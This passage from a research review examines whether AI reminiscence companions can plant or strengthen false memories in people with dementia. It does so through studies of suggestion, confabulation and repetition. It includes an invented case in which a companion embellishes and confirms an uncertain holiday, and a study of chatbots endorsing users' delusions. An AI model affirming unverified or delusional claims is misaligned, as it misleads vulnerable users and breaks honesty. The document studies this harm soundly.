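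An AI companion that mentions the same invented seaside holiday every afternoon might have a similar effect, since each conversation could make the story a little more familiar without leaving a memory of where it came from. This is an inference, because Budson and colleagues repeated true words within an experiment, and the false word came from the participants' own associations. No study appears to have repeated a misleading remark to patients day after day and then tested their memory.

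Suppose, hypothetically, that each mention of a false story has a 5% chance of leaving a lasting trace in a patient's memory, and that the mentions are independent. After 30 daily mentions, the chance of at least one trace would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the chance per mention is zero for a patient with severe disease, 30 mentions would still leave no lasting trace. A patient with MCI may remember the story after the first day, in which case repetition matters less because the patient did not forget the first mention.

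Repetition may therefore add the most risk for people in between, who forget most conversations but still retain something from them. A researcher who misled them once and tested them the next day would find little effect, and might wrongly conclude that daily use was harmless.

### Checking memories and being sure of them

People can sometimes reject a false memory because it lacks the detail they would expect. Gallo, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Retrieval Monitoring and Anosognosia in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that healthy older adults made fewer false recognition errors when trying to remember pictures than when trying to remember words. Someone who expects to remember a picture's colours and shapes may reject a memory that lacks them. The study also examined anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own impairment, which could give patients less reason to check their memories.

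Pictures seem to help patients avoid false memories less than they help healthy older adults. In the studies that Huan and colleagues pooled, patients' spontaneous false memories exceeded those of healthy older adults by 1.217 standard deviations with pictures, but by only 0.131 with words. Only eight results involved pictures. Huan and colleagues attribute the larger gap with pictures to healthy people using the pictures' distinctive details to reject errors, which patients do less well. Photographs may still help a patient remember a real holiday, but judging by this evidence, they seem less likely to help her notice an invented one.

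Huan and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Dodson and colleagues, who concluded that Alzheimer's disease impairs patients' ability to monitor their memories even more than it impairs the memories' accuracy. If so, a patient's confidence would be a poor guide to whether a memory is accurate, both for relatives and for any AI companion designed to treat confident statements as facts.

Errors that people are very confident about might also contribute to delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. *Increased memory confidence and delusions in Alzheimer's disease* (McLachlan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in 24 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, ten of whom had delusions. The participants read 15 short lists of related words aloud, judged whether 75 test words had been on the lists, and rated each answer from a complete guess to 100% confident.

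McLachlan and colleagues had predicted that people with delusions would be more confident in their mistakes. People with delusions reported a median of 61.5% of their false memories with high confidence, compared with 25.0% for people without delusions, but so few people contributed to this comparison that the gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.135). The only significant result was that people with delusions gave 69.7% of their correct answers with high confidence, compared with 43.5% for people without delusions (P = 0.049).

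Even that result depended partly on one outlying participant, without whom the simple comparison was no longer significant (P = 0.085), although the link remained in a model that accounted for participants' sex. McLachlan and colleagues call the study preliminary. It can't show whether confidence leads to delusions or the reverse, and because it had no healthy comparison group, it can't show that patients in general are overconfident. If the link is real, a companion that assures a suspicious patient that her memory is excellent could do harm even when the memory she has just described is true.

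### Agreeing now and remembering later

Researchers can study agreement that may not reflect a change in memory with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which was designed to assess how people respond to questioning. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes the procedure, in which the examiner reads out a story, such as one about a couple who save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. The participant recalls as much as possible and then answers 20 questions. The examiner says that the participant has made a number of mistakes, however good the answers were, and asks all the questions again.

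The first round produces a score called Yield, which counts how often the person accepts false information in leading questions, such as "Your brother was there, wasn't he?" A second score, Shift, counts how often they change an answer after the criticism. Being asked "Are you sure about that?" may lead someone to change an answer in this way. Some researchers also test recall a week later, according to *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility as measured by the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale?*. If the false details appear then, the questions have affected more than the answers given on the day.

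This distinction would be useful in dementia, but dementia research seems to have made little use of the scale. In *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020) studied how this kind of suggestibility relates to emotion and cognitive ability in 172 adults aged 55 and over, but this was not a dementia sample. Only one of the studies that Huan and colleagues included has "interrogative suggestibility" in its title, and it compared healthy younger and older adults.

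The scale would also need changes for patients. Someone who has forgotten the whole story can only guess, so a high Yield score might reflect poor memory for the story more than a tendency to give in. A week later, the same person might recall nothing, true or false, and the low score for false details would look like resistance to suggestion.

A better experiment would start with something patients can remember for a while, such as making tea with a visitor. Some would then hear a false remark about it, once or every day for a week, and others would hear a neutral one. The researcher would ask a leading question straight away, and a different person would ask again in neutral words the next day. If 60% of the misled patients accepted the false detail at once but only 20% reported it the next day, compared with 18% of the other patients, nearly all of the effect would have been agreement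 in the moment. If 50% still reported it the next day, the remark would probably have changed what they remembered, or at least believed.

These results may not apply to other forms of dementia. Almost all of the experiments concern Alzheimer's disease or MCI, and McLachlan and colleagues excluded people with signs of dementia with Lewy bodies. Huan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Hildebrandt and colleagues, who reported that false recognition helps to distinguish Alzheimer's disease and one form of MCI from other dementias. In frontotemporal dementia, judgement can fail while memory for recent events is still fairly good. A person with this condition might accept a companion's false remark as readily as someone with Alzheimer's disease, but remember it for much longer.

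## Does agreeing with a confabulation strengthen it?

Some false memories start with the user, not the AI. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a 77-year-old housewife, A.R., who began telling her husband about journeys she had never made, especially when she saw pictures of cities around the world. When doctors asked about the trips, she gave plausible explanations for the inconsistencies and for her lack of photographs. If she told an AI companion about a week in Lisbon and it replied that Lisbon sounded wonderful, she might become surer that she had been there, or more likely to tell the story again.

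### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

A provoked confabulation is a response to a question, while a spontaneous one comes unprompted. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) gives an example of a provoked one from a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. This severe memory disorder usually results from a lack of vitamin B1 in people who drink heavily. When a doctor asked the woman how her illness had begun, she said that she'd had such a sore throat that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

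Belli and colleagues class A.R.'s journeys as spontaneous, although pictures often set them off, so the boundary between spontaneous and prompted confabulation is not sharp. Their other patient, A.G., a 58-year-old office worker, told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with a lover. Later he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house.

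According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer in 1901 separated dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which fill a gap in memory, and Kopelman later introduced the terms most researchers now use for the two types. Belli and colleagues cite studies that found no significant correlation between how much patients produce one type and how much they produce the other.

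Most confabulations sound ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that bizarre or fantastic ones made up less than 5% of the total in their group's studies. Far more often, patients mistook a habit or repeated event for a specific occasion. One man, while waiting for his own brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. An AI companion that knows little about its user could be fooled in much the same way.

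Dalla Barba and La Corte regard confabulation as a defining sign of Korsakoff's syndrome. It also occurs in dementia, though Belli and colleagues say it is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. They add that people with Alzheimer's tend to produce provoked confabulations in the mild stages and spontaneous ones in the advanced stages. A.R. and A.G. were unusual because both confabulated spontaneously from the start.

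Precise rates are harder to establish. In one study that El Haj and colleagues describe, nurses and doctors noticed spontaneous confabulations only occasionally in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Mendez, Fras and colleagues (2011), in *False Reports from Patients with Frontotemporal Dementia*, searched the records of 48 people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and found false reports in four (8%). Two of the four said a partner was having an affair, which may have been a delusion, while others described fictitious marriages to film stars or continuing contact with a dead relative. Medical records include only what a clinician thought worth writing down, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

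### Measuring confabulation

Researchers usually measure provoked confabulation with the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions developed by Gianfranco Dalla Barba. The version that Belli and colleagues used has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 areas. They cover specific events in the person's life, their plans, where they are, what day it is, general knowledge and facts about themselves. In two of the areas, the right answer is "I don't know". An earlier interview by Dalla Barba includes questions of this type, such as what the person did on 13 March 1985. The examiner classifies each answer as correct, a confabulation, another kind of error or "I don't know".

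A.R. confabulated on five of the 165 questions. A.G. answered all 165 correctly, even though he was still confabulating spontaneously. A companion that tested its user's memory with a quiz could therefore rate him as reliable and then accept his account of his sister.

Carers can notice confabulations that a quiz misses. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* describes the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List, on which carers rate the confabulations they observe. The list distinguished people with Korsakoff's syndrome from other people with alcohol problems better than Dalla Barba's battery did, but the raters knew each person's diagnosis, which may have influenced their scores.

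### Three explanations and what they imply about agreement

The main theories of confabulation concern how the false memory arises, so what they imply about a listener's agreement is a matter of inference.

One theory holds that confabulations are mostly true memories in the wrong place in time. The woman with the sore throat probably did miss school once and have a mother who called the doctor. In Dalla Barba and La Corte's version, patients confuse particular events with routines, and they make similar errors about the present and the future. El Haj and colleagues cite some support for this theory, which is that Alzheimer's patients who were more confused about time also produced more spontaneous confabulations. If the theory is right, agreeing with a confabulation should make little difference to whether it returns, because the old routine that produces it is already well established.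 Reminding the person of the date and place might help more than disputing the story. But the theory does not easily explain journeys that never took place, and only two of A.R.'s five confabulations on the battery involved habits.

The strategic retrieval hypothesis attributes confabulation to a failure in searching memory and checking the results. A wrong memory comes to mind and feels strongly right, and the person accepts it without further thought. If so, a listener could do some of the checking. A question that expresses doubt might prompt the person to search again, if they still can, while agreement would remove a reason to do so and could make the memory feel even more right. Of the three theories, this one gives the clearest reason to expect agreement to do harm.

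The reality-filtering hypothesis from Armin Schnider's group places the failure earlier. Normally the brain suppresses active memories that are irrelevant to the present before the person becomes aware of them. If this filter fails, a retired man may set off for work because his memory of going to work seems to apply today. A listener's reply comes too late to affect that failure, but it could keep the memory active and so make it more likely to intrude again. Arguing about whether he still has a job might do this as much as agreeing would, so the time spent on the story could matter more than whether the listener accepts it.

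### Telling witnesses that their guesses are right

Psychologists have tested how confirmation affects healthy people who invent an answer under pressure. They call this forced confabulation and, unlike in clinical confabulation, the person knows at first that the answer is a guess.

In the first study of this type, Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) showed children and college students a nine-minute clip from a film about a summer camp. An interviewer then asked some questions about things the film had not shown. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the control group could decline to answer. Later, everyone said whether they remembered seeing various details in the film.

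*Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments that tested how confirmation affects adults' memory of answers they invented. Participants watched a video and then had to make up answers in a face-to-face interview. The interviewer confirmed some of these answers, for example by saying "Yes, [participant's answer] is the correct answer". For others, the interviewer said only "O.K." and repeated the answer. A week later, participants had false memories of some things they had knowingly made up, and more of them when the interviewer had confirmed the answer.

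Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, reviewed four studies of confirmation, including this one. They report that confirmation also made participants more confident in their invented answers and more likely to repeat them, and that its effects were still present after one to two months. In a 2007 study by Hanba and Zaragoza, people whose invented answers had been confirmed repeated them more often, gave them faster and expressed less doubt. Riesthuis and colleagues could calculate an effect size for only one of the five experiments in the four studies, so they could not estimate the average effect of confirmation.

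Across 12 studies of forced confabulation with 1,387 participants, the average effect was 0.61 in Hedges' g (95% interval 0.21 to 1.00). This means a person who had to invent answers had about a 67% chance of reporting more false details than someone in the comparison group. But the effect varied greatly with the type of comparison. It was 1.12 when researchers compared questions that people had already answered with new ones, and only 0.32 (−0.06 to 0.70) when they compared people who had to guess with people who did not. The true effect in the second comparison could therefore be zero.

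One reason for the difference may be that a question about something absent from the film is itself misleading, as Loftus found with the barn. In two studies, people who had been free to decline such questions still gave more false answers to them later than to new ones. The comparison between "yes, that's correct" and "O.K." avoids this problem because both replies followed a question about something absent and an invented answer. The extra false memories after confirmation are therefore good evidence that the confirmation had an effect.

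A carer or companion who hears an invented answer faces a choice like the one in the experiment. They can let it pass with "O.K." or confirm it with "yes." In healthy adults, confirming the answer led to more false memories. Chan and colleagues' police chatbot used similar confirmation, but mixed it with other kinds of persuasion.

Some invented events take time to become false memories. In a study by Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008), participants watched a film in which a camp counsellor lost her balance and fell. An interviewer falsely told some of them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank and say who was responsible. After a week, participants who knew that the test would include false events accepted the prank no more reliably than the control group. After eight weeks, participants recalled the prank as part of the film, even if they had rejected it earlier. Chrobak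 and Zaragoza later proposed that an invented event is more likely to become a memory if it explains something that happened.

Accusations of theft often explain something real, such as a missing purse. Belli and colleagues note that A.G.'s sister regularly looked after his house and had probably moved things around. A story that explains a real puzzle may last longer than one about an imaginary picnic, particularly if a listener agrees with it. This is speculation in A.G.'s case, since the prank experiments involved healthy people and nobody recorded how his relatives replied to him.

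These results are hard to apply to patients, mainly because the participants knew they were guessing. Confirmation gave them a reason to drop their doubts. A patient who is already certain has no such doubts, so agreement might have less effect on her belief. It could still encourage her to repeat the story or add to it.

However, when Riesthuis and colleagues pooled three studies by Pezdek and colleagues, people who chose to answer when they could have said "I don't know" were more likely to form false memories than people who had to answer (g = 0.36). The answers they made up may have come to mind more easily or seemed more believable from the start, as a patient's confabulation does. But Riesthuis and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the analysis left out everyone who had sensibly said "I don't know".

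Patients also vary in how certain they are. Mendez and colleagues identified four people with frontotemporal dementia who, when challenged, seemed unsure where their beliefs had come from but held to them anyway. Agreement may have the most effect on patients like these, who doubt a story but cannot reject it. The same could be true of someone with MCI who wonders whether she is remembering a holiday correctly.

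### Correcting confabulations after brain injury

Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tested correcting confabulations instead of agreeing with them. Most of their 20 patients at a hospital in Granada had had strokes, head injuries or burst blood vessels in the brain. All had been confabulating for at least three months without improvement and acted on their confabulations. Some tried to leave for work, and others tried to walk despite being paralysed on one side.

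Ten patients received nine treatment sessions over three weeks. In each session, they studied 12 items, such as words, news stories, pictures of famous people and photographs from their own lives. They recalled the items immediately and again after ten minutes, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one. After each round, the therapist told them which answers were right and wrong and showed them the original material as proof. The therapist also advised them to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

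The other ten patients waited for three weeks without treatment. Both groups took three memory tests before and after this period. They received no feedback on the tests, which used material that did not appear in the treatment sessions. The table gives their average scores.

| Type of response | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
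| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Wrong about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

Confabulations fell by 73% in the treated group and rose by 19% in the waiting group. The treated patients gave almost twice as many correct answers as before and left about as many questions unanswered, so the drop did not come merely from answering fewer questions. Five patients in the waiting group later received the treatment, and their average then fell to 11.0 confabulations.

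Relatives and therapists also reported changes outside the tests. All ten treated patients had acted on their confabulations before treatment, nine of them daily. Afterwards, only one still did so, occasionally. In the waiting group, all ten still did so daily after three weeks.

Triviño and colleagues say the benefit lasted more than 18 months, but they followed up only five patients, each once. Three patients tested after three months averaged 14.7 confabulations, with large differences between them. One patient tested after nine months had none, and another tested after 18 months had six. The last two results are encouraging for those patients but don't show how long the benefit usually lasts.

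The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned patients to groups in order of referral and later by where they lived, not at random. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and relatives knew whether the patient was receiving treatment. The researchers analysed the results from the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest. The difference is too large for these problems to explain easily, but they could have exaggerated it.

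### Does confirmation have the opposite effect?

Even if correction reduces confabulation, the trial doesn't establish that agreement increases it. The trial compared correction with waiting, and nobody systematically agreed with the waiting patients. The treatment also included memory practice, visible proof, advice not to guess and regular attention from a therapist. Any of these could have helped, and an agreeable listener wouldn't necessarily reverse their effects.

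Because the waiting group got worse, Triviño and colleagues suggest that letting patients confabulate leads to more confabulation. The increase may have other causes. These patients left about ten fewer questions unanswered on the second test, so they may have become more willing to guess. Their relatives had also probably been contradicting them for months rather than agreeing, since the researchers had selected people whose confabulations caused frequent arguments with their families. If anything, the waiting group's results show that contradiction at home doesn't stop confabulation.

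Triviño and colleagues think that occasional, unsystematic correction can make a confabulation worse. Relatives seldom have conclusive evidence, and patients may trust them less than they trust a therapist. Patients can also defend a confabulation by inventing something else, as A.R. did when she explained why she had no photographs of her travels. A companion that says "I don't think that happened" without proof might prompt the same kind of defence. The treatment succeeded with material that the therapist could check completely, which is seldom possible in a conversation about someone's past.

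Triviño and colleagues describe two earlier single-patient reports in which treatment also relied on consistent feedback. One patient kept a diary, and a therapist compared the confabulations in it with what had really happened. He improved after 76 sessions over three months. The other practised noticing when he swore, which his therapists hoped would improve his general control over what he said. His confabulations decreased after 51 sessions. These cases fit the idea that people can learn to monitor themselves better, but they too provide little evidence about the effect of agreeing with a confabulation.

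### From brain injury to a progressive disease

The trial excluded people with dementia, and Triviño and colleagues call for studies of the treatment in Alzheimer's disease. They argue that their patients improved quickly because the ability to check memories had survived the injury but was not being used. Three weeks would have been too short to rebuild that ability if the injury had destroyed it. If they are right, the treatment might help people in the early stages of dementia but should become less effective as the disease damages this ability. People with Alzheimer's disease are also likely to lose any gains eventually, whereas patients recovering from a stroke may keep them.

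Poor memory alone may not prevent people from benefiting. After treatment, the patients in the trial still recalled an average of only about two words from a list of 16 after a long delay. They seem to have become more careful without becoming much better at remembering. Dalla Barba and La Corte note that people with severe amnesia perform normally or almost normally on some tasks that do not require conscious recall. A person with Alzheimer's disease might similarly develop a habit of caution from sessions she has forgotten.

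One patient in the trial, a 74-year-old woman with MCI caused by disease of the brain's blood vessels, had a condition somewhat closer to dementia. She acted on her confabulations every day both before and after the waiting period, but had stopped by the end of treatment. One case cannot show that the treatment works in MCI, especially since A.R.'s spontaneous confabulations became less frequent over 14 months without any such treatment. Confabulation can evidently decrease for other reasons, even while memory is getting worse.

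The witness experiments provide direct evidence that confirmation strengthens invented answers in healthy people, and the trial provides direct evidence that correction with proof can reduce confabulation after brain injury. The idea that a companion's agreement strengthens a confabulation in dementia is an inference from both to a different group. It is plausible for people with MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease, who may still have doubts that agreement could remove and enough memory for the effect to last. It is much less certain in advanced disease, where a patient may forget the reply within minutes and repeat the same confabulation whatever the listener says.

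An experiment could test this with harmless stories that patients already tell repeatedly and that relatives know to be false. For two weeks, a visitor would agree with the story for some patients, say only "I see" to others, and ask a third group for more details without agreeing or disagreeing. A different person would then ask every patient a neutral question about the period of their life in which the story is set. If 60% of the first group told the false story again, compared with 40% of each of the others, agreement would probably be strengthening it. If the rate was 60% in both the first and third groups, the cause might instead be the extra attention to the story, as the reality-filtering hypothesis implies. An AI companion that avoided agreeing but kept asking for details could then do just as much harm.

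## How reminiscence companions add, confirm and store errors

A companion's developers decide whether it should agree with a story, ask for more detail or add something of its own, and what it should store about the user. Products differ, but usually the software gathers instructions and notes, a language model uses them to write a reply, and the software saves something for the next session. An error saved in one session becomes part of the material for the next.

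### How a session works

A language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself. Before each reply, the companion's software puts together a block of text, called a prompt, and the model continues from it. Any detail the companion gives about a person's life either comes from that prompt or is made up.

Developers normally begin the prompt with instructions on how the AI should behave. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes MeBo, a voice companion for older adults. The companion reacts briefly to what the user says, asks one question at a time, and uses sensory details to help people remember and tell their stories.

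The prompt may also include a profile of the user. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents Speaking Memories, a reminiscence system for people with dementia that runs on a robot with a tablet. Before a session, relatives or carers upload photographs, stories and answers to a survey about the person's life and care. GPT-4o then writes each reply from this profile, the photograph on display, the conversation so far, the person's latest words and up to three pictures of their face. The prompt also contains advice on how to lead reminiscence.

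After months of use, a companion may have more notes than it can usefully put into every prompt, so the software has to search them. One common method turns each note and the user's latest words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the user's words. MeBo uses this kind of search but gives priority to unfinished matters, so a note about last week's sore knee comes before older notes about the beach. The search can retrieve false notes, because closeness only indicates that a note is on the same subject.

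The model then writes its reply, and the software reads it aloud. Afterwards, MeBo searches the exchange for facts, worries, plans and the user's exact words. It compares them with its existing notes to separate new information from duplicates and possible corrections. If the user consents, it also keeps a journal, adding new material on a topic to the existing entry. Each stored fact is labelled "You said this" or "MeBo noticed". Users can correct or delete these facts, and relatives can correct details with the user's permission.

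Comparing new statements with old notes can reveal only that stories conflict, so it can't identify a false story that the user tells the same way every time.

### A holiday that may not have happened

The following conversation is invented. Joan is 79 and has mild Alzheimer's disease. Her daughter has told the companion that Joan grew up in Leeds with a younger sister, Maureen, and has uploaded an old photograph of the two girls in summer dresses beside a low wall. Nobody in the family knows where the photograph was taken. The girls may have been on holiday or in a park near home.

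When the photograph appears, Joan says, "That's Scarborough. We went every summer with Dad." The companion replies, "Every summer in Scarborough with your dad, how lovely! I can picture you and Maureen running down to the sand with your buckets. What did the water feel like?" Joan laughs and says it was freezing and that Maureen dropped her bucket and cried. After the session, the software saves a note that reads, "Spent every childhood summer in Scarborough with her father and Maureen. Maureen once lost her bucket in the sea." A week later the companion begins, "Last time you told me about your summers in Scarborough, when Maureen lost her bucket in the sea. Did your dad go in after it?"

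The companion added the buckets, confirmed the yearly holidays, and repeated both a week later as established facts. Its replies follow from instructions that sound sensible, such as to be warm, use sensory detail and build on what the person says, and not because anyone designed it to mislead Joan.

It is now hard to tell where the bucket detail came from. The companion mentioned buckets first, but the label "You said this" would still be accurate because Joan did say that Maureen dropped the bucket. Joan may also forget where the idea came from, as Zindulka and colleagues' participants often did after putting a chatbot's idea into their own words. The note also contains a new error, since Joan never said that the bucket fell in the sea.

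### Adding a detail

A companion could also add details to a picture. Joan's daughter might use AI to sharpen the old photograph, fill in a missing corner or turn it into a short video. Any of these could add something that was never there.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested how such changes affect memory in 200 American adults with an average age of 38. Participants looked at 24 photographs of everyday life, news and documentary subjects for two minutes. They played Pac-Man for two minutes and then viewed a second set, which differed between four groups of about 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The third group saw five-second AI-generated videos based on the original photographs,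 and the fourth saw videos based on the edited set.

Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and a wrong answer counted as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| What people saw the second time | False memories | Average confidence in them (1 to 7) |
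|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group. People who saw the edited photographs themselves also had significantly more than the control group, and the two edited groups did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw videos of the original photographs did not differ significantly from the control group. Changing what a picture shows therefore seems to matter more than turning it into a video.

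Edits to the background, weather or time of day raised the rate of false memories from 9.5% in the control group to 33.3% in the group that saw videos of edited photographs. Joan's photograph gives little sign of where she was, so if an editing tool added a strip of sand behind the wall, she would seem to have proof that she was in Scarborough.

The experiment is only a rough guide to reminiscence, because no group in it looked at pictures of their own past. People saw two versions of a stranger's photograph a few minutes apart, so some may have remembered both and confused which came first. Joan has no original view of the beach to compare with a generated one, and those summers were about seventy years ago, which might make an invented scene easier for her to accept. But she knew her own childhood far better than the participants knew pictures they had seen for about five seconds each.

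The second set of pictures carried a label saying AI had enhanced them. No group saw the edited pictures without a label, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced errors, though Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such labels may not be enough to protect people. A label might help Joan even less, because she could remember the picture and forget the warning, as Mitchell and colleagues' patients seem to have done with statements labelled false.

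Younger participants had slightly more false memories than older ones. The estimate implies that a 60-year-old would make about one fewer error out of 12 than a 20-year-old. Huan and colleagues found the opposite average age difference for suggestion. But the participants here were again online volunteers, and the oldest was 73.

Murphy and colleagues found that deepfakes misled people no more than text did, so the sentence about the buckets might affect Joan as much as a picture of them would.

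### Agreeing with the claim

Some developers design their companions to be affirming. Zhao and colleagues designed Speaking Memories to use short, clear sentences, prompt the person's story gradually, and offer affirmation and emotional validation. They took these principles from dementia care, where they serve a good purpose. A listener can affirm Joan's pleasure in the photograph without confirming where it was taken. But "Every summer in Scarborough with your dad, how lovely!" affirms both, and a model instructed to affirm may not separate them. Software also enforces limits on mental effort and safety in the robot's replies, but a false reply can meet those limits.

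Sycophancy is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. A researcher can ask a model a factual question, object to its correct reply, and count how often it changes its answer. Nobody knows whether Joan went to Scarborough, so a model could do well on such a test and still agree that she went. Measuring that tendency requires conversations about someone's past in which the researcher knows what happened.

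*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient, and many had theories that mixed pseudoscience with mysticism. The study used a language model to classify all 390,447 messages by whether they endorsed a delusion. By this measure, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

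The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that it will divided by the probability that it won't. Each delusional message raises the log-odds for later messages by an amount that starts at β and shrinks to βe^(−λt) after t turns by the affected speaker. The effects of several messages add up. Each effect has a half-life of ln 2 divided by λ, measured in those turns.

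| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect on their later ones. An increase of 1.09 in log-odds roughly triples the odds, which would raise a 10% chance of endorsing a delusion to about 25%. It makes sense that earlier messages have this effect, because a language model continues from text that includes its own replies. Once Joan's companion has spoken of summers in Scarborough, it is more likely to go on talking as if they happened.

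The evidence that the chatbots influenced the users is weaker. A version of the statistical model without that influence fitted the logs significantly worse, so the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next. But another cause, such as a worsening illness, could have affected the whole conversation. The participants were also unusual because they had severe experiences and donated their logs to a study of harm. Ten of them mainly used GPT-4o, an older model, and the model was unknown for eight others.

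Mehta and colleagues also did not test whether anyone came to remember an event that had not happened. They studied beliefs, and only indirectly, because the labels describe what people wrote, not how sure they were. Their results are better evidence that a companion will keep agreeing with Joan once it has started than that its agreement will change her memory.

### Saving the claim and raising it again

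In those logs, the effect of a chatbot's delusional message on its own later messages halved about every two and a half turns. A saved note could cancel this decay, because the software can put the claim back into the prompt weeks later. The note may also sound more certain than the user did. If Joan had said "I think it was Scarborough", a short summary could easily leave out "I think".

Joan hears the story again each time the companion raises it. In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how repeating false details affects healthy students. In their first experiment, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery, worked on Sudoku puzzles, and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. The interviews gave six false details,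 such as the wrong name for the bank. Some students read each false detail once, and others read it in all three interviews. On the final test, the students chose between the true detail and the false one.

Students who had read a false detail once chose the true one 56% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had read it three times. On details the interviews left out, the groups scored 70% and 68%. Repetition therefore made the false details more influential without making students worse at the test in general.

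The second experiment, with 268 students, used filmed interviews. Accuracy on the false details was 61% after one mention and 54% after three. Other students also encountered each false detail once, but with the details spread over all three interviews. They scored 57%, which was not significantly better than the 54% after three mentions. O'Donnell and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the same comparison had shown a clear effect in the first experiment.

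They also pooled 19 results from 12 studies and found an average repetition effect of Hedges' g = 0.38 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.59). This means someone who encountered the misinformation several times had about a 61% chance of doing worse than someone who encountered it once.

Repeated details had the same effect whether they came from one witness or three. When the researchers pooled their results with an earlier study's, the effect of having more witnesses was almost zero (g = −0.01, interval −0.18 to 0.15). They suggest that people respond to how easily a detail comes to mind and pay little attention to how many people mentioned it. If so, a companion that keeps mentioning Scarborough could be as persuasive as several people who each mention it once.

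Relatives could also repeat the claim without realising where it came from. Speaking Memories produces summaries and reports for carers. Suppose a system like it sends Joan's daughter a report that mentions Scarborough, and she asks Joan about it. Joan then hears the story again from someone she trusts. If the daughter adds it to the profile, it will look like something the family already knew.

These experiments are much shorter than the time a person spends with a companion. The repetitions came within 10 to 20 minutes, and most of the pooled studies compared one mention with two or three. O'Donnell and colleagues expect a stronger effect when the mentions are further apart, because people generally learn better from spaced repetition. But they say that too many repetitions might reduce it. In Joan's case, forgetting between conversations might also weaken the effect.

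Joan's growing certainty would not be good evidence that she went. In the first experiment, students' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on details the interviews had omitted, but a very poor guide on details the interviews had misstated.

*Remember You* reports interviews with 26 people, aged 17 to 40, who used simulations of the dead that keep returning to stored material. The users chose what to tell the simulations. The woman with the scarf story entered warm memories of her grandmother and left out family troubles. The system drew on this selection in its replies, and Li and Lan believe this strengthened those memories more than others. Another woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that.

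Errors sometimes reminded users that they were talking to a machine. But one man excused his simulated uncle's lapses on the grounds that old people forget things, and a user who makes such excuses is less likely to question an invented detail. The woman with the scarf is the only user quoted as unsure whether an event had happened, so the interviews show that this confusion can occur but not how common it is.

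### What trials of these systems have measured

Rahman and colleagues tested MeBo with 20 adults aged 66 to 78, each in one 90-minute video call. To imitate a year of use, they filled every account with the history of a fictional 65-year-old called Alex Mitchell, including family details, a garden photograph and a wedding song. Participants acted as Alex in eight scenes but also drew on their own memories. The conversations ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

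The participants gave MeBo an average usability score of 87.75 out of 100. They reported better moods and more social connection after the session than before. The study had no comparison group, so these improvements might have come from talking about the past or from a researcher's attention. The researchers also measured enjoyment, loneliness and how empathetic MeBo seemed. They did not check whether people's memories were accurate or whether MeBo had changed them.

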